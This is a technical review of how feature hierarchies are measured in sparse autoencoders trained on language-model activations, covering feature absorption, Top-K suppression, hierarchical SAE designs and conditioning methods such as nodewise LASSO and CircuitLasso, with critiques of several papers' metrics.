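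A high score on new tokens can mislead if the sample is unrepresentative. A rule for the feature that best matched the letter b scored 0.93 on a test sample, but its F1 against the feature's activity over the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The feature was also active on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to represent a b somewhere near the start of a word. The test sample contained a fixed number of tokens of each kind, not their true proportions, so a rule could score well despite being too broad.

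Cao and colleagues' reconstruction score has the advantage of needing no descriptions. But someone still has to look at examples to decide that a low-scoring pair is unrelated, and the evidence Cao and colleagues give for this consists of individual cases.

A third approach takes the concepts from a dictionary. *HiPACE* (2026) uses families from WordNet, each with a parent concept and several children, and measures

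gap = parent's score − average of the children's scores

where each score reflects how closely a semantic direction computed from the model's activations matches the SAE's decoder directions. To check that a result depends on the family, it swaps the true children for children from other families while keeping their number the same where possible. It also chooses the exact statistic on one group of families and applies it unchanged to another. With this design, a language model's gift for finding patterns can't create a hierarchy. The price is that it tests only families that WordNet's editors recognised, and a gap is a property of a whole family, so it doesn't identify which parent-child links are right.

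### Why a small parent does better

Both studies find that coverage alone admits many false parents, though they worked on different models and kinds of text. Both address this by requiring a parent to be no broader than necessary, which Cao and colleagues enforce using directions and Zhang and colleagues using counts.

Base rates partly explain why the counts work. A parent that is active on under 1% of tokens and covers 70% of a child's activations has a lift of at least 70. A parent that is active on over 10% of tokens can't have a lift above 10, even with perfect coverage. The meaningless feature in GPT-2 small is active on 20% of tokens, so it belongs to the group in which one pair in 37 passed.

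A parent that is active on few tokens can also include fewer unrelated ones. In a vocabulary of 169,000 tokens, a parent below the 1% threshold is active on fewer than 1,700. If its child is active on 500 of these, a single concept for the parent has to apply to at most 1,200 more. A parent at 20% is active on about 34,000 tokens, and few concepts that can be described in 20 words apply to that many.

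Some of the difference may come from the children, though. In the table, the child's own rule fitted 89% of its tokens when the parent was specific and 33% when the parent was very wide. A child that is mostly inside a small parent has to be small itself, and small features seem easier to describe: 33% of children in a random sample had an accurate rule, compared with 22% in a sample of much larger children. Isolating the effect of the parent's size would require comparing children that are equally easy to describe and differ only in how wide their parents are.

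A feature's position in the hierarchy is a poor guide to whether it has a describable meaning. Zhang and colleagues compared 60 parents, 60 children and 60 features with neither a parent nor a child, all of similar size, and concluded that the three groups were about equally easy to explain. The pass rates were 22% for parents, 22% for children and 7% for unattached features, so unattached features may be somewhat harder to explain, but most features in every group failed.

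Zhang and colleagues consider the links to specific parents a reliable hierarchy that needs no labels. "Reliable" overstates the result, since about three in ten pairs fail, but the rule is easy to apply as a first filter because it uses only counts that researchers already have. It would miss a fault like the time feature's, where a parent of moderate size gains a child through weak activations. The reconstruction score could catch that fault, but it would require training a probe for each child.

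### Why perpendicular features can still be nested

Zhang and colleagues found that the encoder directions of a child feature and its parent are nearly perpendicular. This suggests that the nesting of their activations doesn't reflect a built-in relation between the two features, since one might expect such a relation to appear in their encoder weights.

This is surprising because, when the child's and parent's directions are perpendicular, some possible activation vectors always activate the child but not the parent. A ReLU feature is active when a weighted sum of the vector's entries exceeds a threshold, so it is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible vectors. The child's side can lie entirely within the parent's only if the two boundaries are parallel.

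A model with two-number activation vectors shows what happens instead. Let the dog feature be active when the first number is above 1, and the animal feature when the second is. Suppose the model produces these vectors:

| Word | Vector | Dog feature | Animal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 2) | active | active |
| cat | (0, 2) | – | active |
| lamp | (0, 0) | – | – |

The animal feature is active whenever the dog feature is, because no word produces a vector like (2, 0). If "hot dog" did, the nesting would break even though neither feature had changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute nesting to the data distribution rather than the encoder. Their experiment with unlabeled clusters in a plane supports this, since the positions of the points were enough to create a hierarchy.

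Cao and colleagues' derivation helps explain the weights. If training makes each encoder discount what the other feature already accounts for, their formulas imply that the cosine between the two encoder directions is also near zero.

The conceptual reading could still be right. The corner at (2, 0) could be empty because every dog is an animal, which is also a fact about which cases occur. It could also be empty because the sample contains no hot dogs, or because two topics always appear together. A researcher can't distinguish these explanations from the weights, and so has to look for text that would fill the corner.

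### Starting from human categories

A hierarchy can have links that make sense to people without containing the hierarchies people use. Zhang and colleagues also tested for these, starting with 1,628 concepts defined by spelling or by hand-written lists, such as weekdays and months. For each concept, they found the least active feature that covered at least 70% of its tokens. They then checked whether the features for pairs of nested concepts, such as words that start with "st" and words that start with "s", were nested too.

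Of 58,104 comparisons across the 36 SAEs, only 0.8% preserved the nesting. In 39% both concepts led to the same feature, in 29% neither feature contained the other, and in 30% the broader concept had no suitable feature. The nesting failed, for example, for words starting with "tw". Letter features respond to a letter near the start of a word, so both the t feature and the w feature cover these words. In one SAE the w feature was smaller, so "tw" was placed under w instead of t.

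Meaningful categories did only a little better. When a list such as weekdays was paired with a broader group containing it, such as time, 12% of comparisons preserved the nesting and 60% gave two features with neither inside the other. Random subsets of the broader group, matched in size to the lists, gave two separate features in 13% of comparisons, so small samples alone do not explain the separation.

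The two directions of the study aren't directly comparable. In tests that start from features, the language model can make up a description for any feature, while tests that start from human concepts are limited to the features the SAE has. All the tokens also appeared in a spelling task with no natural context, so the study would miss any feature that depends on the meaning of a sentence.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, instead used the short sentence "This is a …" and looked at all the features active on a word. They compared these sets of features with categories and typicality ratings from psychology, in which people judge, for example, a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin. The overlap between the sets recovered the category boundaries no better than the model's own activation vectors did, and was essentially unrelated to the typicality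 ratings within a category. It matched the similarities between the model's own vectors more closely than it matched human judgements.

Bolik and colleagues also tested inheritance directly. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" comes before it, with others joining them. Using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, they found that such adjectives change the active features substantially more than they change the concept for people. SAEs can do better, since in artificial data with known concepts, sufficiently wide ones kept most of the original features when a second concept appeared. But an SAE that always keeps the same number of features active cannot pass this test, because every feature that "yellow" adds must displace one that was active on "shovel".

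## How does training a sparse autoencoder change the hierarchy that is measured?

Training an SAE can hide a hierarchy that the model has. The SAE is trained to reconstruct activations with few active features, and it can use fewer when one concept is strictly nested in another. If every dog is an animal, the dog feature can include the animal direction along with its own, and the animal feature can be inactive on dogs without making the reconstruction worse. The two features would then never be active together, even though the model represents both concepts whenever the input involves a dog. Other parts of an SAE's design have the opposite effect and create nested features whether or not the model nests the concepts.

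### Why the parent feature goes silent

*A is for Absorption* proves that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1 for a parent concept and a child concept. The model's activation vector is p when only the parent concept is present and p + c when both are. The child concept never occurs alone. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child feature takes over:

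| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | p − δc | p |
| Child | c | c + δp |

On a token with only the parent concept, the parent feature has a value of 1 and the child feature 0. On a token with both concepts, the values are 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sum of the feature values, which the penalty acts on, is not the same. Its average is

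P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(parent only)

The average number of parent and child features active per token is lowest under full absorption (δ = 1), when the parent feature is inactive on every token that has the child concept. If 4% of tokens mention animals and 1% mention dogs, this average falls from 0.05 without absorption to 0.04 with full absorption.

Absorption reduces the sum of feature values slightly less than the proof suggests. The child's decoder vector gets longer as δ grows, and a longer vector needs a smaller feature value to produce the same output. Many training procedures fix the length of decoder vectors at 1, in which case the child feature's value has to rise to √(1 + δ²). The sum on tokens with both concepts still falls from 2, but to about 1.41 instead of 1.

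### Four concepts, with and without nesting

The same paper trains an SAE with four features on artificial data with four concepts, whose directions in a 50-dimensional space are perpendicular to each other. Concept 0 is present in 25% of samples and each of the others in 5%. When all four occur independently, the SAE recovers them perfectly, with one feature for each.

The researchers then made concept 1 occur only when concept 0 did, but kept its overall frequency at 5%. The feature for concept 0 still had the right decoder direction, but was now active only when concept 1 was absent. The feature for concept 1 was active on the right samples, but its decoder direction had become a mixture of both concepts. The two independent concepts were unaffected.

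These firing patterns imply the following values for concepts 0 and 1 and their features:

| | Independent | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of concept 1 by concept 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Coverage between their features | 0.25 | 0 |
| Phi between the concepts | 0 | 0.40 |
| Phi between their features | 0 | −0.11 |

The strictly nested pair looks less related than the unrelated pair when measured by the SAE's features. Lowering the coverage cut-off can't recover the link, because the nested pair's features no longer overlap.

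In a more realistic version, the strength of concept 0, the parent, varied. Its feature then stayed weakly active on many samples that also had concept 1, the child. The paper calls this partial absorption. When both concepts had a strength of 1, the parent feature's value was 0.22 and the child feature's was 1.27. With decoder vectors of length 1, these values correspond to a δ of about 0.78. The child feature always supplies that much of the parent's direction, so the parent feature is active only when the parent concept is stronger than that, and it was inactive at a strength of 0.75. Ignoring weak activations therefore discards many of the remaining samples on which both features are active.

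A loose hierarchy can survive training better than a strict one. When concept 1 occurred without concept 0 in 5% of cases, the parent feature kept a value of 0.67 on samples with both concepts. If any positive value counted as active, coverage would be about 0.95.

The word "short" is an example of full absorption in a real SAE. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature identifies words that start with S fairly well, but it is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's is, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

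Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature on that token. After the researchers removed the letter's direction from the feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore represented the first letter of "short", and the gap in coverage came from the SAE.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, and there was more of it in wider and sparser ones. The measure counts a case only when the parent latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent dominates in its place, so it probably misses many cases where absorption is partial or shared among several latents.

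A proof about the lowest possible loss doesn't guarantee that training reaches that loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 256 concepts packed into 64 dimensions. None of 200 training runs produced a feature that met the study's strict definition of a merged pair, and neither did any of 3,300 further runs with a faster training method. But none of the SAEs recovered the full set of concepts, even without nesting, and their features were active 10 to 28 times too often. These SAEs failed before absorption could become the main problem, so we can infer little from them about SAEs that do find recognisable concepts.

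### When the children disappear instead

*HiPACE* uses "absorption" for nearly the reverse outcome, in which one parent feature replaces several child features. Suppose an input involves k children of the same parent, such as apples, bananas and pears. Each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a component of length α that is perpendicular to the parent's direction and to the other children's components.

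If an SAE pays λ for each active feature, it can encode the input in two ways:

- Using only child features costs λk, with no reconstruction error.
- Using only the parent feature costs λ, plus an error of α²k because all the children's own parts are lost.

The parent feature is at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5, this boundary is 0.5 with two children and 0.33 with four. At λ = 0.4, the loss for two children is 0.8 with their own features and 0.9 with the parent's feature, so keeping them separate gives the lower loss. For four children, the corresponding losses are 1.6 and 1.4, so merging them gives the lower loss.

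Under the formula, the parent feature can give a lower loss than child features only when at least two children are present at once. With one child present, the loss is λ using the child feature and λ + α² using the parent feature. This restriction is awkward for hierarchies built from tokens, since a single word usually names one member of a family. The formula also assumes that the SAE uses only child features or only the parent feature, although a trained SAE can have both kinds.

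On artificial data, the predicted boundary was within about 5% of the observed one in all 30 settings. But this check compared the losses of the same two strategies, so it mostly confirms the algebra. The prediction was close for actual trained SAEs in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept a parent feature alongside features for the parts specific to each child.

The first test on a real model failed. The researchers had predicted in advance that in Pythia-160m, a small open language model, a higher estimated boundary would go with less absorption across 50 families of words from WordNet, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The actual correlation was +0.41. They measured absorption by how often the same feature was the most active one across a family's words, a measure that depends strongly on family size. They also presented the words one at a time and used family size in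 place of k, even though the formula gives no prediction for a single child.

They then developed the gap measure from the previous section, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the parent and the children. On new families, its correlation with the estimated boundary was −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, after adjusting for family size. Testing on new families makes it unlikely that they picked a statistic that worked only by chance.

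Still, with family size held constant, the estimated boundary depends only on how much a family's members differ. So the result shows that the parent's direction is relatively prominent in the SAE when the members have similar activations, which could be true without any trade-off between error and sparsity. A direct test would be to train SAEs with different penalties and check when the child features disappear. In another experiment, adding the parent's direction to the model's activations in layer 6 raised the model's preference for the parent category, but adding a child's direction raised it by the same median amount.

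### Is the absorbing feature really a child?

Zhang and colleagues used the first-letter task to test the usual account of absorption, in which a child feature takes over from its parent. They found 7,067 absorbing features in 31 SAEs, and none lay below its parent in the hierarchy. In 99.99% of cases, neither feature lay below the other.

Finding that an absorbing feature isn't below its parent feature in the hierarchy doesn't tell us whether the underlying concepts are nested, because absorption itself makes this finding more likely. In the toy model, the child concept lies entirely within the parent concept, but their features are never active together.

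The tokens that activate the absorbing features are better evidence. In the SAEs with the most absorption, about half of these tokens don't start with the relevant letter. One SAE's main feature for S missed 682 test tokens that start with S, and one other feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S. Other absorbing features cover a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor", so they aren't special cases of starting with a particular letter.

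We can extend the earlier proof to overlaps like these. If the child concept sometimes occurs alone, the child feature wrongly adds δp on those tokens, for a squared error of δ². Balancing this against the saving gives

δ = λ × P(both) / [2 × P(child only)]

up to a maximum of 1, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. For λ = 0.1, δ is 0.95 if the parent concept is present on 95% of the child's tokens, but only 0.05 if it is present on half of them. Absorption can thus occur without strict nesting, but this mechanism makes it weak unless the nesting is close.

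It therefore doesn't fully explain why the parent never fires alongside the absorbing feature when half of that feature's tokens don't start with the letter. The parent may stay inactive partly because letter features also respond to their letter near the start of a token, so some of those tokens may still contain the parent's direction.

Each account seems right about some cases. "Short" always starts with S, so absorption by a feature for that word fits the parent–child account, while the "st" feature fits the overlap account. *A is for Absorption* suggests that researchers might use absorption to recover hierarchies, for example by looking for child features whose decoder directions contain a parent's direction. Judging by the letter task, many of the pairs they found this way would be overlaps.

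Missing coverage isn't proof of absorption either, since only 19% of the tokens that a letter's feature missed were absorbed. Many Indonesian verbs starting with "ber" failed to activate the feature for B, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's own weak encoding of their first letter. Of 84 such verbs that a linear probe still classified correctly, only one was absorbed. A researcher who assumed that the model represented the parent strongly on the other 83, and that the SAE had failed to capture it, would overestimate the structure in the model.

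### Suppression under the Top-K rule

A Top-K SAE computes a value for every feature, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing the sum of the values. Whether a feature is active therefore depends on the other features' values as well as its own.

Zhang and colleagues give a small example with K = 2. For an input x, three features have the values 1, x + 2 and 2 − x:

| x | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Active features |
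|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Feature 1 has the same value throughout but is inactive at x = 0 because both of its competitors are stronger there. In an activity table, it would look as if the feature had stopped responding.

The same thing happens to parent features in Gemma 2 2B. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a child feature was active and its parent was not. In SAEs with K = 20, the parent's value before selection was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random feature. So in most of these cases the parent responded, but the selection rule removed it.

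However, most of the suppressed parents fell well short of the top-K cutoff. In SAEs with K of 80 or more, their median rank was between 500 and 2,900. That is still high among the thousands of features in the dictionary, but K would have to be far larger to include them. This fits the earlier finding that coverage rises as the SAEs allow more active features.

A researcher could recover some of the hidden overlap by calculating coverage from the values before selection. But training does little to make the values that the rule discards accurate, so a weak positive value may not mean much.

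Competition also qualifies the earlier point that features of the same SAE can't influence each other. Lowering one feature's value before selection can let another into the top K. This is a causal effect, but it isn't a causal edge in the model because it happens inside the SAE, which researchers attach to the model to measure it.

### Correlated concepts in the training text

The text used to train an SAE can also change its features. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) tested this by varying the text while leaving the language models unchanged. They generated about 383,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how strongly two of these properties were correlated. In one version, sentences about science were more likely to be positive. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, then measured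 how closely each concept's best feature tracked that concept in separate test sentences.

Most methods, including classifiers trained with the correct labels, got worse once the correlation between two concepts exceeded 0.5. One contrastive SAE design kept working until the correlation was perfect. The models were the same throughout, so the decline came from changing the text used to train the SAEs and classifiers. An SAE trained on a narrow collection of text could therefore have features that reflect which topics appear together in that collection, and a hierarchy built from those features would reflect this too.

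Even when features tracked single concepts well, Mueller and colleagues found that each concept was usually spread over many features. Adding features to a classifier stopped helping much only once it had at least ten. This spread can remove links from a hierarchy. Suppose ten features each respond to a different tenth of all animal words, spread evenly across the kinds of animal. Together they cover every token on which a dog feature is active, but each covers only about 10% of them, so a cut-off of 0.7 would leave the dog feature without a parent. Counting the ten as one unit would restore the link, but the researcher would first have to know that they belong together.

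When the researchers steered the model by changing the values of features that each tracked a single concept, the model's behaviour often changed with respect to other concepts too. This happened even with SAEs trained on text without correlations between the concepts. Tracking a single concept therefore doesn't guarantee that changing a feature will affect only the concept it seems to represent.

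### SAEs designed to have a hierarchy

Researchers have changed the SAE to address these problems. Some designs discourage absorption, and others allow a child to be active only when its parent is.

In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest nested dictionary might contain the first 1,000 features, the next the first 4,000, and so on. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations using only its own features, and training minimizes the sum of their errors.

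With the Matryoshka design, absorption no longer lowers the sparsity penalty without raising the reconstruction error. Suppose the smallest dictionary has an animal feature but no dog feature. On a dog token, the activation vector is p + c. If the animal feature is active, the small dictionary misses only c, for a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the error is 2. With equal weight on every dictionary and λ = 0.1, leaving the animal feature inactive adds 1 to the error and lowers the penalty by at most 0.1. In tests on artificial concepts arranged in a tree, Bussmann and colleagues found that standard SAEs absorbed the parent features and that the Matryoshka design reduced the problem.

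The design encourages general features, but it doesn't specify which later feature belongs under which early one. The design also affects base rates, because a small dictionary that has to reconstruct everything does best with features that are useful on many tokens. Some of the coverage by early features may come from these base rates alone.

The hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues and the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues go further, with a gate that sets a child's value to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The Tree SAE arranges its features in layers, and each layer has to improve on the reconstruction from the layers above it. Training periodically moves children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens to new parents, with more children going to parents that have a larger total reconstruction error on the tokens where they are active. If two parents have total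 errors of 90 and 30, for example, four children would be split three to one, which gives an error of 30 per child. A parent can therefore get many children because it is active often or reconstructs poorly, regardless of its meaning.

Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs match or exceed other designs on measures of absorption and on reconstruction. These gains are useful to anyone who wants features that are easier to organise, but the gate guarantees perfect coverage for every assigned pair. If a parent is active on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens and an unrelated feature on 100, with an overlap of 10, coverage is 0.10, as expected by chance. Making the second feature a child of the first causes the gate to silence it on the 90 tokens where the parent is inactive. The child is then active only on the 10 shared tokens, so coverage rises to 1 and lift to 10, even though the model hasn't changed.

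Further training may hide the mismatch by adapting the child to the tokens where its parent is active. The reconstruction score isn't conclusive evidence either, because the training loss rewards good reconstruction.

A tree also allows each child only one parent, whereas *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) introduces an SAE that allows several. In one experiment, the researchers inferred sets of parents for the features of a fully trained SAE and used them to correct the SAE once. The measured absorption fraction fell from 42% to 28%, while reconstruction quality and the average number of active features barely changed. We therefore can't use reconstruction quality to determine which of two quite different patterns of nesting is closer to the model's own.

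Checking a built-in link requires a measurement that the gate can't affect. One option is to train a linear probe for animals directly on the model's activations, using labelled text that contains no dogs, and then run it on sentences about dogs. If the probe detects an animal there, the model's representation of dogs shares something with its representations of other animals. If it doesn't, the SAE's perfect coverage may be due entirely to the gate.

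## Does conditioning on other features separate direct links from indirect ones?

Coverage and correlation score two units at a time, so neither can show whether the link between two units runs through a third. Conditioning means checking whether two units are still related when we hold other units fixed. It can remove an indirect link only if the activity table includes the unit that explains the link.

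### Partial correlation

Units A, B and F from the earlier example form a chain. They are active on 1,000, 100 and 40 of the 10,000 tokens, and their correlations are 0.28 for A–B, 0.63 for B–F and 0.18 for A–F.

The *partial correlation* of A and F given B subtracts the part of their correlation that B accounts for:

r(AF given B) = [r(AF) − r(AB) × r(BF)] / √([1 − r(AB)²] × [1 − r(BF)²])

Since 0.28 × 0.63 is 0.18, the numerator is zero, and the link between A and F disappears when we condition on B. Among B's tokens, F is active 40% of the time whether A is active (38 of 95 tokens) or inactive (2 of 5). F is never active outside B's tokens. So once we know whether B is active, knowing whether A is active doesn't help us predict F. The other two links remain, at 0.22 for A–B given F and 0.61 for B–F given A.

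Transitive reduction also removed the link from A to F, but it would have done so regardless of the counts within B's tokens. Unit C is active on exactly the five of B's tokens where A is inactive, yet it sits below A in the reduced graph just as F does. The partial correlation between A and C given B is −0.08, so conditioning distinguishes C from F.

Suppose B is missing from the table, perhaps because nobody could interpret it. We then can't condition on B, so the A–F correlation stays at 0.18 and looks like a direct link. If the table instead contains a feature that misses 40 of B's 100 tokens at random, the partial correlation of A and F given that feature is still 0.08. Feature absorption also makes features miss tokens, though not at random.

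Conditioning can also make unrelated units look linked. If two unrelated units each have a correlation of 0.6 with a third, their partial correlation given the third is −0.56. This is the collider pattern again, so conditioning on more units doesn't always make the analysis more reliable. We also can't infer the direction of influence from a partial correlation of zero, because the graphs that fit it are Markov equivalent.

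### One regression per feature

For variables with a joint normal distribution, the zeros in the inverse of the covariance matrix mark the pairs that are independent given all the others. An SAE can have more features than the researcher has samples, and then the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* avoids the inversion by running a separate regression for each unit, which predicts that unit from all the others. Each regression minimises

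½ × average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients)

The second term is the LASSO penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The units with non-zero coefficients become the predicted unit's neighbours in the graph. Researchers call the whole procedure *nodewise LASSO*.

In the chain example, with A, B and F rescaled to a variance of 1 and λ = 0.1, B's coefficient for predicting F is 0.63 − 0.1 = 0.53. The remaining association between A and F is 0.18 − 0.28 × 0.53, or about 0.03. That is below λ, so A's coefficient stays at zero. Without B as a predictor, A's coefficient would be 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08, and the graph would contain a false direct link between A and F.

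*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) applies this to language models. It first shortlists candidate neighbours for each feature by their support (the tokens on which features are active), then runs nodewise LASSO and compares the results with what chance would produce on resampled data. The features come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models that covers every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest. The text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and WMDP-bio, a biology collection made for research on hazardous knowledge.

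The resulting graphs are sparse and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods link features with related meanings. Some of the structure appears in both collections of text, and some in only one. Neither the features' raw correlations nor the similarity of their decoder directions explains the graphs well. Conditioning therefore produces graphs that differ considerably from the raw correlations, but this difference doesn't show that the graphs are more accurate.

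*preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives more detail on a similar procedure. It uses an SAE with about 131,000 features from one layer of Gemma 2 27B and shortlists neighbours by correlation instead of support. An edge counts only if each feature helps to predict the other. The analysis runs on 30 samples of text, each paired with a control that shuffles every feature's values separately:

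| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges found | Edges expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Chance could explain almost all the edges that appear at least once, but only about 3% of those that appear at least twice. The 302 most stable edges include a group of nine features for possessive pronouns and a group of five for "has been". Most of the smallest groups seem to be near-duplicate features. Overall, the strength of an edge is only weakly related to how similar the two features' decoder directions are.

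The shuffled control can't show that the edges are direct. Shuffling each feature separately destroys every relation between features, so any real association is stronger than what remains in the shuffled data, including one that runs through a feature the regression left out. The 3% figure is an estimate of how many edges are due to chance, and the share of indirect edges could be much higher.

Shortlisting by correlation also discards some links that only conditioning would reveal. Suppose X has a correlation of 0 with Z and 0.8 with Y, while Y and Z have a correlation of −0.5. The partial correlation of X and Z given Y is then 0.77. This is another case of two influences cancelling. A regression on both X and Y would find the link, but shortlisting has already removed X. The post describes its graphs as a refinement of the correlation structure.

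The edges in these graphs have no direction, and features of the same SAE don't cause one another. The graphs are most useful when a hierarchy is read as a grouping by similarity, because they can separate features that belong together from features that only share a neighbour. They don't show which features sit above others, and the post lists hierarchy as a question for later work.

### CircuitLasso and the order of the layers

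Using features from different layers gives the edges a possible direction. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which predicts units in later layers from units in earlier ones with the same LASSO penalty. It fixes all coefficients that would point backwards at zero, so the regression only selects which of the permitted links to keep.

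The layer order also prevents one of the errors above. CircuitLasso never conditions on a later unit when estimating the causes of an earlier one, so it cannot create a link between two causes by holding their shared effect fixed. The order can't establish that a link exists; that still depends on the regression.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on InterpBench, a collection of semi-synthetic transformers whose circuits are known. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and with EAP-ig, a more accurate variant that averages gradients. These are the average errors per network on the 16 synthetic cases, with a row added for a method that never reports an edge:

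| Method | Missed edges | False edges | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 2.34 |
| EAP-ig | 1.65 | 0.54 | 2.19 |
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 3.08 |
| No edges at all | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 |

As claimed, CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and faster, taking 16 seconds per network instead of 49. But its accuracy is modest. The average network has 3.3 true edges, of which CircuitLasso finds 1.4. It makes only about one fewer error per network than reporting no edges would. On one network with 8 true edges, the two methods each made 11 errors.

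To match the other methods, Yin and colleagues also ran this test on a combination of normal prompts and the corrupted versions that patching uses. The corrupted prompts add variation in exactly the behaviour under study, and a researcher with only a general collection of text would not have them.

There is no such answer key for SAE features. Yin and colleagues ran 8,551 grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences through GPT-2 small, averaged each feature's values over the tokens of a sentence, and predicted the 32,768 features of each layer from those of the layer before. Some of the links look sensible, such as those connecting a layer 12 feature for words ending in "-self" to similar features in layers 8 through 11. But the residual stream carries whatever earlier layers wrote, so these links may mostly reflect information that later layers leave unchanged.

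Another link runs from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call it spurious and suggest that the two concepts often appear in the same sentences. In one of the sentences, "He said that himself was hungry," the "-self" feature is active only on "himself", which comes before "hungry", so a hunger feature active on "hungry" can't influence it. Averaging over the sentence removed the word order that would have ruled out this influence.

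Conditioning on the previous layer should in principle be enough, because each layer computes its output from the residual stream that the previous layer left. But the regression uses averages instead of separate tokens, features instead of the full vector, and a linear formula instead of attention and ReLU steps. Anything lost in these simplifications can act as a missing common cause.

Interventions on GPT-2 provided only indirect evidence about the links. Yin and colleagues ablated features and found that CircuitLasso's circuits preserved the model's behaviour about as well as circuits from SHIFT, an intervention-based method. This comparison tests whether CircuitLasso selected important features. The researchers also ablated edges, but by setting coefficients in their own regression to zero. This didn't change GPT-2's computation, so it measured how much the regression depends on each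 coefficient.

### Learning the arrows from the data

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, try to learn the direction of links as well as their presence. They average the activations in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium over each prompt and train an SAE with 256 features, of which exactly 13 are active per prompt. They then take the 64 features that are active most often and look for a table of weights W such that

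C ≈ CW

C contains the features' values on 300 prompts. Each column of W predicts one feature from the others. Without further restrictions, two related features would simply predict each other, so the method penalises loops:

h(W) = trace(exp(W∘W)) − 64

W∘W is the table of squared weights, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The exponential adds up all the routes through the graph, and its diagonal counts the routes that return to where they started. For two features with weight *a* in one direction and *b* in the other, the penalty is 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if *a* or *b* is zero, so the method can keep a link in at most one direction.

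Meherab and colleagues call this the DAGMA penalty, after a method for learning graphs without loops (Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar, 2022). The formula is the older one that DAGMA replaced with a logarithm of a determinant. Both penalties are zero exactly when the graph has no loops, so the difference mainly affects speed and how well the search works.

For three sets of reasoning questions, this produces graphs with 226 to 260 arrows. None of them can be a causal edge in GPT-2, because all 64 features come from the same SAE at the same layer. The arrows describe how the features' averages predict each other across prompts.

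### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

As evidence that the graphs are causal, Meherab and colleagues report a Causal Fidelity Score of 5.65, compared with 1.03 for randomly chosen features. To calculate it, they set a feature to zero in the table C, recalculate its children as CW, and measure the average change in the children, but they do not run GPT-2 with the feature ablated.

In a linear model, we can calculate the result without an experiment. The change in each child is the parent's total activity multiplied by the size of the weight between them. If a feature's values add up to 50 over all prompts and its outgoing weights are 0.2 and 0.4, its children change by 10 and 20. Its calculated effect is the average of these changes, 15, and would be the same even if both arrows were wrong.

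The score then compares the effects of 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with those of 20 random features, and averages the ratios. It doesn't test individual arrows. At most it shows that the features with the most arrows also have larger fitted effects, and even that result depends on how the method handles features without outgoing arrows. It replaces their effect of zero with 0.001 and caps each ratio at 10, so if half of the random features had no outgoing arrows, they alone could contribute 5 points to the score.

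Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap and suggest choosing the random comparison features only from those with outgoing arrows. They consider the reported score a lower bound because the cap reduces extreme ratios. But those ratios are extreme because the comparison feature has no outgoing arrows, so a fairer comparison could well give a lower score.

The random score is also puzzling. If half of the features had no arrows, about a quarter of random pairs would compare a feature with arrows to one without, and those pairs could add 2.5 points. The reported score is 1.032 ± 0.034 for all three sets of questions, although each set has its own graph.

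The comparison methods score 3.38 and 2.48. They choose features by variance and by activation size, whereas Meherab and colleagues choose features by number of arrows and then measure effects along those arrows, on the same prompts used to fit them. Removing the loop penalty lowered their score to about 4.2, which they take as evidence that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. However, the penalty also changes the weights used to calculate the effects.

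### Arrows that follow the variance

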